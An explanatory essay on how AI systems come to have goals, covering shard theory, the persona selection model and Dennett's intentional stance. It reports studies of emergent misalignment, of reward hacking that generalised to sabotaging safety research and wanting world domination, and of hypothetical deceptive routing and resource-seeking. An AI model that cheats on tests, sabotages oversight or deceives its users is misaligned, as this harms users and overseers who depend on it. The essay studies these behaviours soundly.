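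Defenders reply that the theory still rules out some outcomes. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, a scientist in a lab coat got most participants to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. A painting or a dog would not have had this effect. According to shard theory, the scientist did because parents and teachers had rewarded obedience to people who looked like authorities. Pope and Turner admit that they could not have predicted the actual rate of obedience. The reply shows that the theory has some content, but we already know from common sense that a scientist resembles a teacher more than a dog does. Common sense doesn't give us an answer in hard cases like the turquoise bay.

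One proposed remedy is to define shards by the training record. Researchers would collect the weight changes made during training, use a second network to find directions that recur among them, and call each direction a shard. This would at least let them count shards. But the method would be difficult to carry out because it needs a great many weight changes, each as large as the network itself.

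### How several shards could produce one plan

Pope and Turner argue that learning discourages switching back and forth between goals, so the shards come to act through a shared planner. A baby who turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back towards the juice reaches neither. They describe each shard as "bidding" for plans, a metaphor meaning that an active shard influences the planner in ways that have made certain plans more likely in the past, perhaps by bringing a memory of juice to mind.

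They give no formula for combining the bids. The simplest one that fits their description adds them up:

$$S(p, c) = \sum_i w_i(c)\, v_i(p).$$

Here $v_i(p)$ is how strongly shard $i$ favours plan $p$, $w_i(c)$ is how active the shard is in context $c$, and the planner picks the plan with the highest total $S$. Suppose the robot has one shard that favours deliveries and another that opposes spending energy. If the energy shard always has weight 1, and the delivery shard has weight 3 in the blue bay and 1 in the green bay, the robot makes the trade-offs described above.

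Any policy maximises some utility function, so a defender of the stable-goal view can call $S$ a utility function. Observing a single choice could not distinguish that description from one in which context determines which of many values act.

The difference appears when the context changes partway through a plan. Suppose that to deliver an extra parcel, the robot must use 0.5 units of energy to reach the green bay and another 1.5 to finish the delivery. In the blue bay, it values the delivery at 3 and the energy at 2, so it sets out. When it reaches the green bay, it values the delivery at only 1 and the remaining energy at 1.5, so it turns back, even though it has learned nothing new on the way. It has used 0.5 units of energy and delivered nothing, which is worse than not setting out by its values in either bay. An agent with a fixed utility function over deliveries and energy would not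 do this.

In a statistical analysis of a maze-solving network, Peli suggests using this kind of inconsistency to tell the two accounts apart. If the agent is consistent, the shard description might still be more compact, but Peli also allows that some simple, clever utility function could predict the behaviour just as well.

A second possible difference is which plans the agent considers at all. Pope told AXRP that human values work partly by ranking plans and partly by affecting which ones come to mind. People asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body into the street, although that would also get her out. A utility function only ranks the plans that a search has produced. To test whether values also affect the search, an experimenter could suggest a plan the agent had overlooked and see whether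 the agent prefers it to its own. If it does, ranking alone did not explain its first choice. This would not prove the shard theorist right, since the agent may simply have searched too little, like the robot arm that failed because it considered too many useless actions. The shard theorist would also need to show that the plans the agent overlooks depend on its reward history.

Without restrictions of this kind, evidence cannot decide between the accounts. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes that people act by completing patterns from memory and perception, with no numerical reward or utility involved. It argues that this kind of theory and utility theories can each explain everything the other can, so it favours its own for its simplicity. Evidence can help decide if each side specifies in advance what it counts as an outcome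 and what it counts as context. The stable-goal theorist must then predict the robot's behaviour in the green bay from its behaviour in the blue one, and the shard theorist must predict both from the training record.

### Character and the hurried seminarians

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. We often explain what people do by their character, such as their honesty or kindness. In a 1999 paper, Gilbert Harman argued that this habit overlooks the influence of situations, and that there is no evidence that people have character traits of the kind these explanations assume. John Doris, in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998), argued more cautiously that the psychological evidence casts doubt on the idea of character found in Aristotle and his modern followers. This position is called *situationism*.

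Situationists rely partly on an experiment at Princeton, reported in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*. Darley and Batson (1973) asked 40 theology students to prepare a short talk and then walk to a nearby building to give it. Some were to speak about careers for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured man after two religious officials pass him by. The experimenter told some students that they were late, others that they should go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a shabbily dressed man slumped in a doorway.

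Sixteen of the 40 students offered some kind of help. Of those with time to spare, 63% helped, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of those who were late. Of the students who were about to speak on the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. Darley and Batson report that this difference was not statistically significant, but with so few students the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Questionnaires about the students' religious outlook did not predict who would stop.

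*The Indispensability of Character* (2001), a reply to Harman, quotes his view that a person of good character will act much as anyone else would in the same situation, apart from random variation. Shard theory agrees that situations have a powerful influence, but it expects people with different reward histories to respond differently to the same situation. This is closer to the view of Doris, who allowed for "local" traits. For example, a sailor might reliably show courage in rough weather with friends aboard, but much less elsewhere.

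The experiment doesn't show that the students' values changed with the situation. Lyons-Padilla, in *Take Time to Be a Good Samaritan*, points out that people short of time have to choose between helping and their other goals, and that people with time to spare notice more around them. A student whose values never changed could therefore stop when he had ten minutes free, and walk on when someone was waiting for him or when he had barely noticed the man. The result does refute the simple view that kind people help no matter what they have to give up. It would support shard theory in particular only if the students had made different trade-offs with the same beliefs and the same things at stake, as the robot does in its two bays.

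Defenders of character have another reply, which is that traits predict behaviour averaged over many situations even if they predict single acts badly. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren many opportunities to lie, cheat and steal, and found that honesty in one kind of test had a correlation of only about 0.23 with honesty in another. But much of what affects a single test is peculiar to that test, and averaging removes it. If any two tests have correlation $r$, the averages of two separate sets of $k$ tests have correlation

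$$r_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}.$$

With $r = 0.23$ and twenty tests in each set, the correlation between children's average scores on the two sets is about 0.86, so some children are more honest than others on the whole.

By the same mathematics, the correlation between a child's average and her behaviour in one new test cannot exceed $\sqrt{r}$, or about 0.48, however many tests an observer has seen. The calculation also assumes that the new situations are roughly the same mix as the old ones. A robot that has made half its trips from each bay will have a stable average willingness to spend energy, but that average will be wrong as soon as the depot closes the green bay. The reply therefore supports using character as a summary of past conduct, but is much less help for predicting a single important action in an unfamiliar setting.

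According to *Virtue Ethics and Social Psychology*, some philosophers think the experiments require a radical change in how we think about virtue, while others think they are irrelevant to ethics.

### Top-down control

Another objection is that shard theory describes only part of how people learn and decide. Critics with a background in neuroscience say that it fits conditioning well but explains little about top-down control. For example, a thirsty office worker might reach for a carton of juice in the fridge, remember that it belongs to a colleague, and take water instead, even if nobody has ever punished him for taking that colleague's juice. People also learn a great deal by imitation and from what others tell them, and they can deliberately direct their attention towards a long-term plan.

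A shard theorist would answer that the control is itself a learned influence. People have rewarded the office worker for considerate behaviour since childhood, and thinking about the owner of the carton activates that shard. The failure of so many diets also suggests that conscious plans compete with other influences and often lose. This answer is plausible, but if every rule, promise and long-term plan counts as a shard, the claim that people are made of shards rules out very little, and the theory has to rely on its predictions about reward history.

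Twin studies indicate that about half of the variation in personality traits is heritable, which raises a related difficulty for Pope and Turner's claim that genes cannot directly encode a value such as honesty. They can reply that genes affect the learning process, for example by making one child more attentive than another, and that these differences lead to different values. The dispute matters less for AI systems, which inherit no genome, but it weakens the case for using humans as evidence about them.

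### Could the shards merge into one goal?

Some critics accept that training produces shards but doubt that the shards will last. They complain that the theory's supporters neglect the most interesting question of how a rational agent could emerge from a collection of shards.

The robot's two bays show why it might. Suppose the robot accepts a delivery from the blue bay that uses 2.9 units of energy and declines one from the green bay that would use 1.1. If it did the reverse, it would make the same number of deliveries and save 1.8 units, and neither shard would lose anything. Similar savings remain available until the robot values an extra delivery at the same amount of energy in both bays, at which point a single utility function describes it.

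Supporters of shard theory have their own accounts of how values might come together. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* suggests that some shards in a large network could be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another, which might explain how people's values change when they reflect on them. A shard that involves planning can also gain influence relative to simpler ones by keeping the agent out of situations that activate them. For example, someone who wants to be healthy can choose a route home that avoids the sweet shop, so that their craving for sweets is activated, and therefore rewarded, less often.

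Pope told AXRP that people also apply their values to themselves. Most would willingly take a pill that made them better at one programming language than another, but would refuse one that made them a worse person. On this account, an agent begins its reflection with the shards it already has, and tends to protect those it endorses. Even if shards do merge, the robot only has to settle on one price for a delivery to avoid wasting energy. Any price between one and three would work, and its choice may depend on how strong each shard was beforehand.

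People also disagree about when this would happen. In a discussion of Peli's analysis, one critic predicted that treating systems at or even below human-level ability as pursuing a goal would predict their behavior better than shard theory. Turner offered to bet against this, and said that shards described both humans and GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, better than a single goal did. He added that an agent made of shards can still plan carefully and choose actions for their consequences. A reader of *Shard Theory*, an essay on whether the theory is true of humans, thought the theory was correct for very basic systems but wondered whether larger ones that operate for longer might develop higher-level goals.

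Planning ability alone would not be enough to merge the shards. The robot saves energy only if it considers both bays in the same plan and can keep to that plan after reaching the second. A robot that starts a new plan at each bay could keep wasting 1.8 units every time, even if it were an excellent planner.

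## A character selected by context, with the character's goals

A network that has learned to predict text can continue letters written by a miser or by a philanthropist. On the persona view, the goals behind an answer belong to whichever character the network is simulating. The same network could therefore pursue opposite goals in two conversations, even if each character had perfectly consistent preferences.

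### From simulators to the Assistant

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) build on "Simulators", an essay that a writer known as Janus posted in 2022. They distinguish the simulator, which is the network plus the procedure that draws words from its predictions, from the characters it produces. In their view, the characters can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none. A user who provokes a chatbot into making threats brings out a nasty character, but that character is no more the network's true self than a polite one is.

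Shanahan and colleagues compare the choice of character to a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, fails to guess it, and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person who had thought of a teapot would name the teapot both times. The researchers conclude that the chatbot never settled on an object. They think it also keeps a range of possible characters open, and that this range narrows as the conversation goes on. They add that a chatbot able to keep notes hidden from the user could write its choice down.

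They were writing about networks fresh from pre-training, and they warned that the line between simulator and character might start to break down after further training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at the AI company Anthropic, extended the idea to finished assistants such as Claude in February 2026. Stated formally, *the persona selection model* makes four claims:

1. Pre-training teaches the network a distribution over characters, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like (helpful, rude, manipulative).
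2. Post-training updates this distribution, with each training example serving as evidence. If the Assistant answers $x$ with $y$ in an example, hypotheses that predicted this answer gain weight, and hypotheses that predicted the opposite lose it.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the context at run time affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. The Assistant's behaviour is a key determiner of what the AI system does. To predict the system, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

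Marks, Lindsey and Olah allow that the Assistant may not explain everything the system does, that it may differ between contexts, and that post-training can teach new abilities. They also accept that the network sometimes drops the character altogether or portrays it badly.

That last allowance makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any strange behaviour could be explained as a poor portrayal of a character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that it does, told the user that it doesn't, and then apologised and reversed itself. Few people behave like this. *The persona selection model* treats the episode as a clumsy attempt to portray someone who is knowledgeable but also tends to answer "no" to such questions, which may be right.

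### How text selects a character

The mechanism has three steps. Text is evidence about who is speaking, the network uses the evidence to infer a character, and the character's aims shape what comes next. If $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is a possible continuation and $c$ ranges over characters, then

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(x \mid c')\,P(c')}, \qquad P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c).$$

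The network need not calculate these sums explicitly. The claim is that its predictions behave roughly as if it did.

Suppose a language model steers the delivery robot, and its prompt includes a courier's log of earlier trips. The numbers here are invented. Before reading the log, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the courier being conscientious and 0.2 to the courier being a penny-pincher. A conscientious courier takes the reliable route A 95% of the time, and a penny-pincher takes it 20% of the time. The model then reads that the courier skipped a recharge to save money. A conscientious courier would write such an entry with probability 0.1, and a penny-pincher with probability 0.6. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which, rescaled to sum to 1, become probabilities of 0.4 for the conscientious courier and 0.6 for the penny-pincher.

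| Log entries | Conscientious | Penny-pinching | Chance of route A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| One skipped recharge | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Two skipped recharges | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.275 |
| Two skipped recharges, both on the dispatcher's orders | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

The last row assumes that both couriers would obey such an order equally often, so you can't tell from their obedience which of them is writing. The robot becomes less likely to take A because a different character is probably choosing, while each courier's aims and the roads stay the same throughout the table.

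Shard theory could also explain why a log about saving money makes the robot thriftier, since the entries might activate a learned aversion to spending. The two accounts differ on what else should change. Shards generalize to situations that resemble the ones in which reward formed them, whereas a character's traits change together because they occur together in people and in fiction. If penny-pinchers in the training text also tend to be curt with customers, a log that shows thrift should make the robot's messages ruder. Post-training should shift the character in the same way, except that the change persists into later conversations.

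This bundling may also explain why the model behaved like the evil Terminator when its prompt gave the year as 1984. The date is evidence about which film's Terminator is speaking, and the model would adopt that Terminator's goals along with the rest of the character.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The best-known evidence for bundling is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. They fine-tuned language models, training them further on 6,000 coding answers that contained security holes the user had not asked for. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code.

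A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, and in 6% on a wider set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. Most answers were therefore acceptable, and the 6% figure better reflects how the models behaved in general.

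In the study's control, Betley and colleagues presented almost the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. If bad code itself damaged the model, the reason for writing it should have made little difference. According to *the persona selection model*, someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's program is probably malicious, subversive or sarcastic, while someone who supplies them on request is only following instructions. The third and fourth rows of the courier's table differ in the same way.

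Others have since reproduced the main effect. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on either insecure or secure code, then asked each of them the eight selected questions 30 times. They report these average alignment scores, where 100 is best:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
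| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The insecure code did far more harm in every case. Secure code also lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points, about a third as much as insecure code did, so part of the damage in that model seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind.

In a smaller model, the control did not yield fewer misaligned answers. Nadaf trained a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters on both versions of the code and collected 400 answers from each trained model. Those trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the effect was weak throughout, but it suggests that stating a harmless purpose does not protect every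 model.

Developers have turned the control into a technique called *inoculation prompting*, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts so that the behaviour no longer counts as evidence of bad character. The protection may be partial. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Dubiński and colleagues found models that passed general tests after this treatment but still misbehaved on prompts resembling their training data. This result fits poorly with the simplest persona account, in which an inoculated model learns nothing bad about the Assistant. It fits shard theory better, because training would have tied the bad behaviour to one kind of context. A supporter of the persona view can reply that the model has learned about an Assistant who behaves badly in that context, but then the two theories make much the same prediction.

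The effect also appears when reward produces the bad behaviour. In *reward hacking*, a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how training measures success, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing its job. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2025 in production training environments, the kind developers use to train real products. According to *the persona selection model*, a Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the model no longer expressed that desire.

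This result matters more in practice than the one about insecure code, because Betley and colleagues chose bad examples on purpose, whereas any developer whose scoring has flaws might reward cheating by accident. The policy-gradient equation explains why cheating becomes more common, but not why sabotage comes with it. The persona view can explain the sabotage too, if cheats and saboteurs tend to be the same characters. Anthropic ran this experiment on its own model and also proposed the theory, so independent replications would be valuable.

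Some of the supporting evidence involves no bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, stating for instance that the United States had 38 states. Earlier, in 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Reinforcement of past actions does not easily explain this, because the model had only read about the behaviour and had never seen a demonstration.

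Models also seem to pick up goals from fiction. Marks, Lindsey and Olah wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4, about needing to hide its "secret goal", and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They consider it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. The test shows that a model can state a goal because it suits the story, so what the model says about its goals is weak evidence of what it would pursue.

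### Rival explanations

In a LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one critic complained that its supporters could have explained the opposite results equally well, and wanted predictions made in advance. Poorly trained programmers write far more insecure code than malicious ones do, so if Betley and colleagues' models had stayed friendly, a supporter could have said that the network had correctly inferred an incompetent but well-meaning author.

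A defender replied that the examples did not look like ordinary mistakes. He estimated that about a sixth of them inserted an unrequested command that gives every user of the computer full access to a file. He also pointed out that malice only has to become a more likely explanation than it was before the fine-tuning, not the most likely one.

A third character shows that both of them are partly right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the network initially assigns 90% probability to a careful programmer, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one, and that they leave a hole in a given answer with probabilities 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. After one answer with a hole, the probability of the careless programmer rises to 62.5% and that of the malicious one to 12.5%. Carelessness is the better explanation, as the critic expects, but malice is also over twelve times as likely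 as before.

The Bayesian picture is better at predicting which traits will increase than by how much. Taken literally, the same calculation would give the malicious programmer about 97% of the probability after ten independent examples, and Betley and colleagues used 6,000. A malicious character might still answer most questions politely, so a rate of 6% does not refute the calculation, but it is no evidence that the model assigns almost all the probability to malice. Marks, Lindsey and Olah themselves think the evidence does not support the strict version of the idea, in which fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses the network already had.

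Other researchers explain the breadth as a side effect of training. Some of the weights adjusted to produce insecure code also affect other behaviour, so unrelated answers change too. Nadaf tested this explanation against the persona view, in which the model infers a character. With a fixed number of bad examples, spreading them over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than two kinds of control could explain. This supports the persona view, because bad advice on medicine, money, sport and code together reveals more about the speaker than bad advice on one of them.

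Another of Nadaf's measurements counts against this explanation. When the weights changed by the same amount, the first step of training on ordinary, harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did. It is hard to see why harmless chat would be evidence of a malicious speaker.

Costa and Vicente suggest that fine-tuning may also damage the network's ability to keep characters distinct. They had each model answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The models trained on insecure code also answered less consistently when asked the same question repeatedly as the same person. Their scores on a general knowledge test did not detectably fall,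 so they had not simply become less capable. This is compatible with the persona view, since a model could both drift towards a nastier Assistant and get worse at portraying everyone. But fine-tuning on secure code also caused most of the loss of consistency, which makes it doubtful that this loss explains the misbehaviour.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial instruction-response pairs with the same content did. Models may still treat text as evidence about character, because a document written by an unpleasant stranger is weak evidence about the Assistant, while a response to an instruction shows the Assistant speaking. The Pangolin result makes this explanation plausible, because the documents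 in that experiment named the assistant they described.

There are also signs that the model does not make a general switch to an evil character. The misbehaviour is uneven across questions, and in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use the network's internal activity before the narrow training to predict which questions would get worse answers. Li and colleagues, cited by Costa and Vicente, predicted harmful responses from a question's distance from the centre of the training data. Prompting a model to play someone evil produced a different pattern. A shard theorist would expect the misbehaviour to depend on similarity to the training examples.

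*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as still open, partly because researchers have tested their explanations in set-ups too different to compare. The best-supported claim is that what an action implies about the person who performs it affects how training on that action generalises. Researchers have found internal directions that correspond to character traits and control some of this behaviour, which makes the claim more credible. It's much less clear that a change of character accounts for the whole effect.

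### Whether the network has aims of its own

Even if the persona view is right about the Assistant, someone who knew everything about that character might still be surprised by what the system does if the network has aims beyond the character's. Whether it does is an important open question, according to Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who describe a range of possible answers.

In one extreme view, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing a friendly mask. It would have its own goals and play the Assistant only to serve them, so it could drop the act in an unusual situation. In the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant, and all the goals belong to the character. There may also be a human-like character playing the Assistant, or a story with its own direction, in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt without planning to.

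An intermediate possibility is a simple "router" that learns which character to simulate. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up and use Alice for everything else. Bob is truthful when he says he doesn't know the results, so the system deceives its users even though neither character does. Questioning Alice and Bob about their honesty would not reveal the problem.

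A router could also serve a goal that no character has. If training rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking, the router might learn to try characters until one holds the user's attention.

*The persona selection model* reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message. In the message, the user promised the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The model showed a systematic bias towards the preferred task across 50 variants that changed the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. Before post-training, the same network gave each side about even odds.

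A pure predictor has no reason to assign higher probability to coin flips that favour the Assistant. The result therefore counts against the strictest operating-system view, but several explanations remain. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict stories that go well for the Assistant, or the Assistant's traits may appear when the network writes in other voices.

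When Marks, Lindsey and Olah gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a data file and continued the file. This makes the shoggoth less likely, because an agent with its own goals would presumably keep them without the formatting, and the researchers usually see no sign of that. But this is weak evidence about a network that reveals its goals only in rare situations, and the researchers do not think their observations settle the matter.

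### Longer reinforcement learning

A system can behave in a goal-directed way without imitating a character. In 2017, networks that started from random weights reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate, so any aims they had did not come from a person in a text. The more reinforcement learning a language model receives after pre-training, the more opportunity it has to develop aims in the same way.

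Marks, Lindsey and Olah give two reasons why this may not have happened yet. First, post-training may mostly bring out abilities that pre-training had already created, though the evidence is mixed. One study from 2025 found that language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while another found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Second, adapting an existing character is an easy way to fit the training examples, because developers mostly reward answers that a helpful and knowledgeable person might give. This second reason would apply less if developers trained systems to run hundreds of factories or interpret genomic data directly, since pre-training offers few characters who do such things.

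Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025. Marks, Lindsey and Olah did not get the impression that the persona view had become worse at predicting behaviour by the end of the year. However, they present this as intuition, and they think the view could become substantially less useful in future.

One participant in the discussion of *the persona selection model* expects the distinction between the Assistant and the network to break down, as Shanahan and colleagues had warned it might. In the scenario he quotes, a model at first gathers information and resources in order to be more helpful. Working through that justification each time takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it. The model then gathers resources for their own sake, like a robot that keeps charging after it no longer needs to. He thinks the goals would still belong to the Assistant,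 but by then the Assistant would be separate from the network in name only.

If he is right, asking what a helpful person would do will become a steadily worse way to predict these systems, even if no hidden second agent ever appears. Another participant suggested looking for the router's kind of deception before that happens, by training a detector on the network's internal activity while the Assistant lies and checking whether the detector also responds when the network switches from Alice to Bob.

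## A goal as the description that best predicts behaviour

A user can often predict a chatbot's next answer by asking what a helpful assistant would say, without deciding whether the goals belong to a character, a router or the network itself. Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett thought that if this reliably gives the right predictions, the system has those beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of, and there is nothing further to decide.

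When we take the *physical stance*, we predict behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples based on Dennett's. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone traces, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The last example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go program from 2016. The network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is short and lets an opponent know what to expect.

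On Dennett's view, then, a system can have a goal without planning how to reach it. He also disagrees with Davidson's claim that a desire must cause the action it explains. Dennett can agree that the courier whose van has broken down isn't cycling for the exercise, since that description wrongly predicts that he will keep cycling once the van is mended. But if two descriptions made the same predictions about everything the courier would ever do, Dennett would say there was no further fact that made one of them correct.

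### Does a goal need something inside?

Representationalists, such as the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a system wants something only if it has an internal state that represents the thing and plays the right part in causing its behaviour, so successful prediction is not enough. A vast table that listed a good reply to every position in Go would seem to pass Dennett's test, because we could predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win, but a representationalist would deny that the table wants anything.

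In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out that nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They look for both in language models. They draw five conditions for representation from the philosophical literature. The internal states must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support sensible reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and come from a selective process such as evolution or training.

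Othello-GPT is a small language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They then trained probes, which are separate classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and these identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. A probe might pick up information that the network itself never uses, so researchers also alter the activity that represents a square and check whether the predicted moves change to match. The researchers also left a quarter of the possible openings out of the training data, and the model still coped with them.

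Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from this and similar work that language models represent the world. But a record of where the pieces are is more like a belief than a desire. Othello-GPT predicts legal moves, but none of these results shows that it prefers winning ones.

The evidence about dispositions to act is weaker. One objection is that a language model can do little because it only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires, and that engineers had already connected a language model to a robot arm that could fetch a bag of crisps. They also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT made more generous proposals after playing the responder. Goldstein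 and Levinstein take behaviour like this as a sign of strategic reasoning. But playing the responder changed the model's offer without changing the rules or the stakes, so a sceptic could cite the same result as evidence that the model's aims depend on the text it has just been given.

Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires. If a small change in wording produces very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as using many means towards one end. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one instance of GPT-4 wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry, while another wants to write a good poem. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it.

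Splitting the model into many agents makes each one coherent, but an observer who works out what one of them wants learns little about the others. A goal of pleasing the user would carry over between conversations, but like the goal of carrying out instructions, it is too general to predict much on its own. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, but they expect representationalists to settle it sooner, because researchers can inspect every part of a network but have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people.

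### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if the observer describes it as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if the observer describes it by the utility function it tries to maximise. If the observer starts out thinking these equally likely, then after seeing a history of behaviour $h$,

$$P(\text{agent} \mid h) = \frac{M_g(h)}{M_g(h) + M_d(h)}.$$

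Here $M_g(h)$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals an agent might have, and $M_d(h)$ is the same average over all possible devices.

One test of this idea used an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. This gives 24 cases with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, devices that never act at random. An agent takes the best route to one of the balloons, with some chance of a mistake at each step. In the table, "surprise" is the negative logarithm of the path's probability under each hypothesis, so a lower number means a better prediction.

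| Path | Surprise, device | Surprise, agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | below 0.001 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | below 0.001 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | above 0.999 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another (agents may change goal) | 64.5 | 30.3 | above 0.999 |
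| The same path (agents keep one goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 | below 0.001 |

The clumsy journey still counts as the work of an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by following simple rules. The last two rows describe the same path, which an observer attributes to an agent if they allow that agents can change goals, and otherwise to a device. The result for the wall-follower also reflects the researchers' choice to give their agents only four possible goals, none of which was to avoid walls.

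Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call their definition "relative" in the paper's title. The answer even depends on how much computing power the observer has. An observer with unlimited computing power could describe any agent as a device that contains a planning program, which would lengthen the description by at most the length of the planner. The intentional stance is therefore most useful to observers with limited computing power, such as humans.

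### How much a goal helps prediction

A delivery robot might be neither fully committed to deliveries nor indifferent to them, so it helps to have a measure of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For each level of success a system could have, they take the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. This assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. They then find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual behaviour:

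$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \ln \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. $U$ is the proposed utility function, $\pi$ is the system's real policy, and $\pi'$ ranges over the maximally random policies just described. The sum covers each decision $D$, where $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available for that decision and $|D|$ is the number of options. The last term subtracts the score of a random guess.

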